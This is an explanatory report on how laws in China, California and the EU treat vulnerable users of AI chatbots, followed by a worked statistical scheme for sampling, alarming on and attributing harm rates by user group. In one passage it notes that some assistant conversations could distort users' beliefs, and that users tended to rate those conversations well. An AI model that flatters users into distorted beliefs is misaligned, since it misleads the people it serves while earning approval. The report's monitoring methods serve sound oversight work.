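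China's rules go furthest in requiring companies to detect a user's state of mind. The Cyberspace Administration of China released a draft in December 2025. The final measures came out in April 2026 and took effect on July 15.

The final scope is narrower than the draft's. The draft, as posted on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, covered products that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with people. The final version requires the emotional interaction to be *continuing*. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists question answering, work assistants and education among the services that are outside the final scope if they don't involve such interaction.

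A general-purpose assistant that only answers factual questions is therefore exempt, while one that offers continuing emotional support could be covered. It is less clear whether the measures cover an assistant built for work that some people treat as a friend, because they don't set a share of users or conversations above which the rules apply. According to Latham & Watkins, the measures probably don't extend to providers outside China.

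Companies that do come under the rules must collect users' ages and details of a guardian or emergency contact. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026) of the measures sets out what they must then detect:

| What the company finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Extreme mood swings | Generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
| Clear signs of suicide, self-harm or another threat to life or health | Intervene with help and contact the guardian or emergency contact |
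| Serious financial loss, under way or already suffered | The same |
| Signs of excessive dependence | Remind the user prominently that the content comes from an AI |
| A user under 18 | Switch to a minors' mode or take other measures set by the state |

The financial trigger is unusual. Someone who tells a chatbot that a scammer is emptying their bank account, even if they seem calm, gets the same kind of intervention as someone at risk of suicide.

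Companies can't offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other services of this kind to children under 14. The protections for older people are much vaguer. Companies must guide them towards healthy use, display risks prominently and answer their requests for help, but the measures don't define an older person by age.

The draft was stricter in two respects. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes a requirement to bring in human operators in cases of suicide or self-harm, and a ban on simulating older users' relatives. The final text includes neither. Without human operators, an automated false alarm could go straight to a user's family.

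Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must send a safety assessment to the provincial regulator. It must cover the number of users, their ages, how long they use the service, and how the company identifies and handles extreme states. This is closer to group monitoring than California's single number, but the measures don't require companies to publish the assessment or calculate a harm rate for each group.

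Fines are also small. The maximum under the measures themselves is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only if someone has been harmed. California can fine a company up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, so a violation affecting six children could lead to a fine of the same size. China's regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a stronger threat than the fine.

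Dong and Wang (2026), writing in a Chinese social science journal, criticise the measures for using a single standard to define vulnerable groups and propose adding mental state. The measures cover acute distress, but someone with a long-term illness who seems calm today would get no special protection unless they were also a minor or an older person.

### Groups missing from all three laws

The laws barely cover language, literacy and inexperience. The EU bans systems that exploit a person's "social or economic situation", which might cover a recent migrant with poor English, but the ban wouldn't apply to an assistant that just gave the migrant a worse answer. California requires companies to write disclosures that children can understand, and to test safety features on representative samples of children and parents every two years. It doesn't require the same for adults who read at a child's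 level.

These three laws do even less for a beginner using a coding agent or a patient who acts on bad medical advice. They don't require anyone to count such cases, though general consumer and product-safety law may help after something has gone wrong.

Some of this restraint makes sense. A law that made companies identify people with low literacy would require them to judge everyone's writing, and many users would resent that. But a company could meet a reporting duty without identifying anyone. A regulator could ask it to put the same questions to its assistant in fluent and weaker English and publish how the answers differ.

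### When a crisis flag becomes health data

The main conflict with European privacy law is over people in crisis. Under Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, companies may not process data about a person's health, including mental health, unless an exception applies. A message about suicidal thoughts may already be health data, and a classifier that labels its author "possible psychosis" creates more health data.

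A label can count as health data even when it is uncertain. In its 2024 *Lindenapotheke* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though customers may be buying for someone else. By the same reasoning, a flag that a user is in crisis could be health data even when it is wrong.

None of the exceptions fits well. Explicit consent is the most obvious, but a company would have to ask users before it knew who was in crisis, and the count would exclude those who refused. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, which is rarely true of someone typing to a chatbot. The exceptions for substantial public interest and for statistics need a basis in EU or national law. A law that required crisis detection with suitable safeguards could provide one, but the AI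 Act's ban on exploitation contains no such requirement.

Publishing only totals, even with differential privacy, doesn't avoid the problem, because the company still has to process users' conversations to calculate them.

The AI Act contains one narrow allowance, Article 10(5), which originally let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they had to delete the sensitive data once they had corrected the bias.

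An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus widened this allowance on July 27, 2026. It now covers providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but the legislators restored "strict necessity".

A company could now argue that it needs health data to check whether its assistant treats people with depression worse than others. It would have to explain why simulated users weren't enough, and its best answer is that they can't show how real users fare. But the allowance is poorly suited to a permanent monthly count, and it doesn't cover alerting a user's family, because an alert doesn't correct bias.

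The groups that the laws leave out are easier to count under the GDPR. Fluency, literacy and inexperience aren't on Article 9's list of special categories of data, so only the GDPR's ordinary rules apply, unless the company also infers something like ethnic origin or dyslexia.

California's privacy problem is different. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that detecting suicidal ideation may involve sensitive health data. After certain serious incidents, Adam's Law also requires an operator to keep the child's conversations about self-harm for at least three years. Parents or a court may need that evidence, but keeping it is the opposite of what Xu and colleagues wanted for labels, which was for them to expire when a crisis ends.

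### Duties that depend on what a company knows

A duty based on actual knowledge applies only once a company knows that a user belongs to the group. California's SB 243 used this approach for minors, and many other states still use a version of it.

There are good arguments for a knowledge standard. A company can't give a child special treatment unless it knows, or at least suspects, that the user is a child. If it were liable for every child it failed to recognise, it would have a strong reason to demand ID from everybody. A knowledge standard lets adults stay anonymous and means a small company doesn't need to build an age classifier.

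A law that imposes special duties only towards users a company knows are minors can reward the company for not looking for them. Suppose half of all minors give their real age. A company that relies on stated ages recognises 50 of every 100 minors and owes special duties only to those 50. A competitor that also predicts age from behaviour, as OpenAI does, might recognise 88. It protects more children, but it also takes on more duties and legal risk.

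It is also unclear when a classifier's prediction counts as knowledge. If 83% of the accounts it flags belong to minors, the company may or may not "know" that a particular flagged user is a minor. A company could avoid the question by turning the classifier off.

Eichen and Leong note that many state laws also apply when a company has *reason to know* that a user is a minor. This helps when a user repeatedly mentions being 13, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers did. But it doesn't help much with a child who only asks about algebra, and a company that analyses less data will have less reason to know which users are minors.

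Under California's new approach, a company that doesn't determine users' ages must give everyone the protections for children, including the two-hour daily limit. Few companies will want to restrict paying adults in this way, so they will usually get the age bracket from the user's phone or computer. Receiving this signal counts as actual knowledge of the user's age. The California Senate Judiciary Committee points out that this is true even if the developer deliberately ignores the signal.

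The state's proposed rules would not let providers rely on a user's own statement of age on the web, where there may be no age signal. Eichen and Leong list facial analysis, government ID and cryptographic proof of age as permitted methods. Their list does not include predicting age from behaviour, so OpenAI may need more than its current system.

This approach has its own drawbacks. More adults will have to prove their age, and a company can avoid most of the law by excluding children altogether. Some of those children will lose a useful tool, and others will gain access by pretending to be adults.

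Adam's Law also makes a duty depend on what the operator knows, in cases where a mistake could be fatal. The operator must notify a parent or offer a direct crisis line only once it *determines* that a threat is credible and imminent, so a company that rarely does so will rarely have to act. Required protocols and audits should limit this problem, but only if auditors test for missed cases. China's measures are better designed on this point because they require companies to identify risks promptly as well as respond to the ones they find.

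Actual knowledge is a sensible condition for contacting a user's parents, but a poor one for deciding what to measure. California's annual report has the same weakness, because a company that detects fewer suicidal users will report fewer referrals and may look safer. Requiring companies to estimate how many cases they miss, using a sample labelled by experts, would remove much of the advantage of detecting fewer.

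## A worked scheme for choosing and tracking groups

A company that wants to estimate how many cases it misses would find little official guidance. Rao and colleagues held three workshops for NIST, reviewed 87 papers, and found a lack of trusted standards for monitoring AI systems after release. One workshop participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. Counting groups of users separately falls mostly under "human factors", which made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research.

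Ordinary statistics can fill part of the gap. Suppose a company runs an assistant that handles 100 million conversations a week. All figures for this company are invented.

### Which groups get their own count

Before the company counts a group separately, it should ask five questions:

- Do members get bad responses more often than other users?
- How much damage does a bad response do to them?
- Are there enough of them to measure?
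- Can the company recognise them, or at least a fair sample of them?
- Could the company do anything differently if the figure got worse?

A higher harm rate is not enough by itself to justify tracking a group, because the difference may come from another group that overlaps with it. For example, new users of a coding agent may have a higher rate only because more of them are novices. If conversations at night go wrong more often only because more of them involve people in crisis, the company should track people in crisis and use the time of day to help find them.

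A group's size matters mainly because it limits how much data the company can collect. A group with 200 conversations a week would need three and a half weeks to produce 700, even if the company examined every one.

A company that asks whether it can recognise a group's members may end up counting whatever is easy to count. Participants in the NIST workshops called this the "streetlight effect", after the habit of searching where the light is good. People who read with difficulty, for example, are hard to identify from their messages, so a company should recruit volunteers to measure the problem rather than ignore it.

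### A small group's share of the harm

If the groups don't overlap and together include everyone, the overall harm rate is:

overall harm rate = sum over groups of (share of conversations × harm rate)

For the imaginary company, with 0.3% of conversations in the crisis group:

0.3% × 8% + 99.7% × 0.1% = 0.024% + 0.0997% = 0.124%

That is about 123,700 bad responses a week, of which 24,000 go to people in crisis. This group accounts for 0.3% of the conversations but 19% of the bad responses.

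If the group's harm rate doubles to 16%, another 24,000 people a week could be affected, but the overall rate rises only from 0.124% to 0.148%. In a random sample of 100,000 conversations, bad responses would rise from about 124 to about 148. Two ordinary weeks differ by at least that much about one time in eight, so someone watching a dashboard that shows only the overall rate could easily mistake the rise for noise.

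To have an 80% chance of detecting the change in the overall rate, the company would need about 370,000 random conversations from before the change and another 370,000 from after it. If it could sample the crisis group directly, it would need only 255 from each period.

These figures give all bad responses equal weight. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) proposes deciding what to escalate by severity instead of raw counts. If a bad response to someone in crisis counts as ten ordinary ones, the group's share of the harm rises from 19% to 71%. The choice of ten is a judgment, so the company should publish the unweighted figure too.

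### Sampling a group that is hard to find

The number of conversations needed to estimate a harm rate *h* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is:

*n* = 1.96² × *h* × (1 − *h*) / *m*²

For a rate of 8% and a margin of two percentage points:

*n* = 3.84 × 0.08 × 0.92 / 0.02² = 707

Since only 3 in 1,000 conversations belong to the crisis group, the company would have to draw about 236,000 conversations at random to get 707 from that group.

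A large company can do that. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that OpenAI estimated rates of bad behaviour from roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model. A language model graded the responses in 19 categories, including mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The rates are shares of all conversations, so a rise could mean that the model got worse or that more users were in distress. A second label for whether the user was in crisis would distinguish these two causes. At the imaginary company, 200,000 conversations would include about 600 from people in crisis, enough to estimate their harm rate to within 2.2 percentage points.

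A more efficient method is to sample more heavily from conversations likely to involve the group, then correct for the oversampling. Suppose the company's classifier flags 360,000 conversations a week and gives another million a borderline score. The table shows a typical week's sample.

| Part of the traffic | Conversations | Sampled | Each one stands for | In crisis | In crisis, with a bad response |
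|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 360,000 | 1,200 | 300 | 900 | 54 |
| Borderline | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 250 | 65 |
| Everything else | 98,640,000 | 8,220 | 12,000 | 0 | 0 |

To estimate the harm rate, the company multiplies each case by the number of conversations it stands for:

(54 × 300 + 65 × 100) / (900 × 300 + 250 × 100) = 22,700 / 295,000 = 7.7%

This is close to the true 8%, with a margin of about 1.5 points, and it takes 19,420 labels instead of 236,000. Without the weights, the result would be 119 / 1,150, or 10.3%.

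Sampling only flagged conversations would give a bad-response rate of 54 / 900, or 6%. The rate is lower in this sample because both the classifier and the assistant recognise distress more easily when people state it plainly. In this example, people the classifier misses get a bad response 26% of the time. They make up a tenth of the group and receive about a third of its bad responses.

The bottom row will usually contain no one in crisis, but it is the only place where the company can discover that teenagers have started using a new slang term for self-harm that its classifier doesn't recognise. Each case there counts heavily, so a single crisis conversation with a bad response would raise the week's estimate from 7.7% to 11.3%. This would happen about one week in nine. It makes more sense to combine the bottom row's results over a quarter and use the other two rows for the weekly figure.

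Scaling up from the sample also multiplies labelling errors. If an LLM judge wrongly labels one ordinary conversation in 1,000 as a crisis, it will produce about eight false cases in the bottom row, which would wrongly add almost 100,000 people to the estimated number in crisis. The company can correct for a known error rate, but experts should also check every crisis case the judge finds in that row.

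*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. It estimates the share of views that go to posts that break a given rule. Posts with more views or a higher risk score are more likely to be sampled, and a small minimum sampling weight ensures that unscored posts can also be selected. The system weights each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection. A language model labels the sample at less than a tenth of the cost of human review, and the risk score is never used as the label.

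Pinterest uses one sample for every breakdown, such as country or age of the post. The imaginary company could do the same, but its sample is designed to measure one group. For a question about all users, its 19,420 conversations are equivalent to only about 8,400 random ones, according to Dobi and colleagues' measure of effective sample size.

Results from deliberately difficult tests can't go into any of these formulas. In its safety documentation for GPT-Live, OpenAI warns that its evaluations are "not prevalence weighted", so results like those from its suicide and self-harm tests don't show how often problems occur in real use.

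### Alarms

Participants in the NIST workshops wanted baselines for normal performance and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. The simplest version is a control chart, which plots the harm rate each week between two limits. The limits usually lie three standard errors from the baseline. With 707 crisis conversations a week and a baseline of 8%:

standard error = √(0.08 × 0.92 / 707) = 1.02 percentage points

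limits = 8% ± 3 × 1.02 = 4.9% and 11.1%

If nothing has changed, a false alarm should occur about once in 370 weeks. A doubling to 16% would almost certainly set off the alarm in the first week. A rise to 10% has only a 17% chance of setting it off each week, so the company would wait about six weeks on average. A cumulative chart, which adds up small excesses from week to week, would usually detect the smaller rise sooner.

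Each group needs its own baseline. Williams and Scurrell note that longer sessions might reflect healthy interest among adults but growing dependence among adolescents. They also suggest measuring coverage as the share of risks at each stage of life that have a test, a baseline and a threshold for escalation. The categories in their proposed framework still need testing.

Testing more groups produces more false alarms. If the company tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level and nothing has changed, it should expect one false alarm per round. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

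The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 groups has a threshold of 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but makes real changes harder to detect. The 5% doesn't have to be divided equally. Because missing a change in the crisis group would do more harm, the company could give that group 2% and share the other 3% among the remaining 19.

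For a monthly review, the company uses the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method. It ranks the 20 *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each in turn with 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and so on up to 10%. It finds the last *p*-value at or below its threshold, and flags that group and all those ranked before it. On average, no more than about 10% of the flags should be false.

Repeated checking causes a similar problem. An analyst who adds each week's data to a running total and tests the total at the 5% level every week has about a one-in-three chance of a false alarm within a year. *Anytime-valid* tests avoid this. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that the results of these tests remain valid however often the analyst checks them and whenever the analyst stops. They need more data than a test planned for a single date.

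Drug regulators have dealt with the same problem for longer. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) applied sequential tests to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 overlapping groups by age and sex, then tested whether any group's share of the reports was more than twice its share of vaccinated people. With a Bonferroni correction, which caused only a small delay, three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34, 61 and 69 reports. A regulator working at the time might have taken longer, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis.

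Reports show relative risk only if the groups report at similar rates. If a group's share of the reports is at least β times its share of users, and its members are at most *b* times as likely as average to report a given harm, then:

relative risk ≥ β / *b*

With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. For assistants, underreporting is the bigger worry. People whose agent has deleted their files will probably complain, but Claude users tended to give a thumbs up to conversations that could distort their beliefs. A test based on complaints could therefore miss the second group entirely. Dai and colleagues show that even when groups report at equal rates, their tests find a larger group sooner than a smaller one with the same relative risk.

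Monitoring also requires a plan for responding to alarms. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what to do with the information once someone had detected an anomaly. Pinterest alerts a member of staff when the weekly change exceeds a set threshold, then labels the same sample again and sends the most influential cases to experts. The imaginary company could start by checking its labels in the same way, because a faulty label is quicker to rule out than a faulty model.

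### Changes in users and changes in the model

A real rise in the harm rate still doesn't mean that the assistant has got worse. Suppose 80% of the crisis conversations are about acute distress without suicidal thoughts, with a harm rate of 5%, and 20% involve suicidal thoughts, with a harm rate of 20%. The group's rate is:

80% × 5% + 20% × 20% = 8%

The next month, the split is 60% to 40%, and the two harm rates are the same as before:

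60% × 5% + 40% × 20% = 11%

If the company applies the new month's harm rates to the old split, it gets 8% again, which shows that the mix of users caused the whole rise. Statisticians call this calculation standardisation. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues for testing separately whether the data have changed and whether the model is performing worse.

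The company should report both the 11% and the standardised 8%. The first shows that more people are getting bad responses, even though the model hasn't changed. The second shows that undoing the latest update won't help.

Standardisation works only for differences the company has measured. Running the new model on old conversations avoids this limit, because the users stay the same. OpenAI researchers tested this method on four GPT-5 series models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). For GPT-5.4, they made their predictions before knowing the rates in real use.

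Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public conversations from WildChat. The predicted rates were typically within a factor of about three of the real ones. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rare failure from a common one, but it could miss a doubling in a failure's rate. Predictions were much worse for agent-related failures, which hardly appear in WildChat's short, older chats.

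Both versions replace only the assistant's last answer. They can't show how the user would have replied, so they will miss harm that builds up over a long conversation.

### Overlapping groups

Five yes-or-no traits produce 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. If each trait applied to 10% of conversations independently of the others, 59% of conversations would have none of them and only 0.001% would have all five. A random sample of 236,000 would contain two or three conversations with all five traits.

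The company can't track every combination of groups separately, but some matter a great deal. Suppose a tenth of the crisis conversations involve minors, whose harm rate is 14%, while the rate for adults in crisis is 7.3%. The crisis group as a whole still has a rate of 8%. To estimate the minors' rate within two percentage points, the company would need about 1,160 of their conversations. A random sample would need nearly 3.9 million conversations to include that many.

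A workable compromise is to report the five traits separately, check the ten possible pairs each quarter, and report a pair separately if it passes the five questions applied to every other group. The formula for overall harm still requires categories that don't overlap, such as minors in crisis, adults in crisis and everyone else.

For very small combinations, the company can combine a few cases with what it knows about similar users. Say it has seen 20 conversations with deaf users in crisis, and 5 of them had a bad response. The raw rate of 25% is unreliable. If the company gives the crisis group's 8% the same weight as 50 conversations, the estimate becomes:

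(5 + 50 × 8%) / (20 + 50) = 9 / 70 = 13%

As more cases come in, the group's own data count for more. The weight of 50 is a choice, though a statistical model can estimate a suitable value from the differences between groups. The drawback of this weighting is that a small group with a truly exceptional problem will look more ordinary than it is.

### Groups that nobody named

In March and April 2026, some users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. One was a bug that affected only people who returned to a session after more than an hour. From then on, Claude kept losing its earlier reasoning and became forgetful and repetitive. Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so together they looked like a vague general decline. At first, Anthropic found it hard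 to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its tests initially failed to reproduce the problems.

Nobody would have listed "people who came back after an hour" as a vulnerable group. Finding such groups automatically is called slice discovery. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that early methods searched through recorded details about each example, so they could find a group only if someone had recorded the right detail. Later methods also look for patterns in the content. Labels are still expensive, but a program can reduce the number needed by choosing which cases a person labels. In tests on toxic comments, *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) identified groups of errors with competitive accuracy using 2% to 10% of the available labels for group membership.

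A program that searches hundreds of possible groups will always find one that looks bad by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested a safeguard called JANUS on Claude Haiku 4.5. It works in three steps:

1. Divide the data in two, and use the first half to compare error rates with and without each property, such as a long question.
2. Shuffle the properties among the examples many times to see how large a difference chance can produce, and keep only the properties that stand out from this.
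3. Check the second half for a difference in the same direction of at least ten percentage points.

In a test with 160 questions about linked tables, JANUS correctly found that the model made more errors on questions that required following a long chain of entries. The model's error rate was 65% on those questions and 7.5% on the others. On two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed no patterns.

That second result is weak evidence, because the samples were small. In simulations of the same size, JANUS detected less than 10% of real differences of 5 to 15 points, so it would probably have missed the imaginary crisis group, whose harm rate is about 8 points above everyone else's. It also produced more false findings than the older Benjamini–Hochberg method. In simulations based on one benchmark, with no real patterns to find, JANUS reported at least one false pattern 8.5% of the time, compared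 with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. A company would do better to use Benjamini–Hochberg, keep the check on fresh data, and collect a far larger sample.

A related approach starts from a model that predicts how likely each response is to be bad. The predictions are calibrated if, among responses given a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to be bad. They are *multicalibrated* if this also holds within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. For each group *g* and each predicted risk *v*:

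share of bad responses among members of *g* with predicted risk *v* ≈ *v*

A company might estimate a group's harm rate by averaging the predictions for the group's conversations instead of labelling them. This average can be badly wrong for that group even if the predictions are right overall.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) describes a set of answers to computer security questions. The answers' average predicted chance of being correct was 76%, and 75% were correct. But only 50% were correct when the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, compared with 91% of the rest, so the errors for the two groups had cancelled out. Adding groups based on the model's reasoning to groups based on topic reduced the prediction error by 4.5% to 15% across four sets of questions. The same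 method would work with groups of users instead of groups of responses.

Standard multicalibration needs a list of groups. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue that this requirement has limited its use in industry, because engineers often don't know which groups to protect, and the definitions change with law and policy. Their method needs only a set of features, such as age and country, and searches for the combinations where predictions are wrong. Meta uses it in hundreds of models. In live tests, it did significantly better than a standard calibration method for 24 of 27 models.

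The company would still have to record those features, which may be sensitive, and label enough outcomes to learn from. It would also have to look at where the method made its largest corrections. Multicalibration makes the risk predictions more accurate but doesn't change the assistant's answers, so a group that gets bad responses a quarter of the time will keep getting them at that rate.
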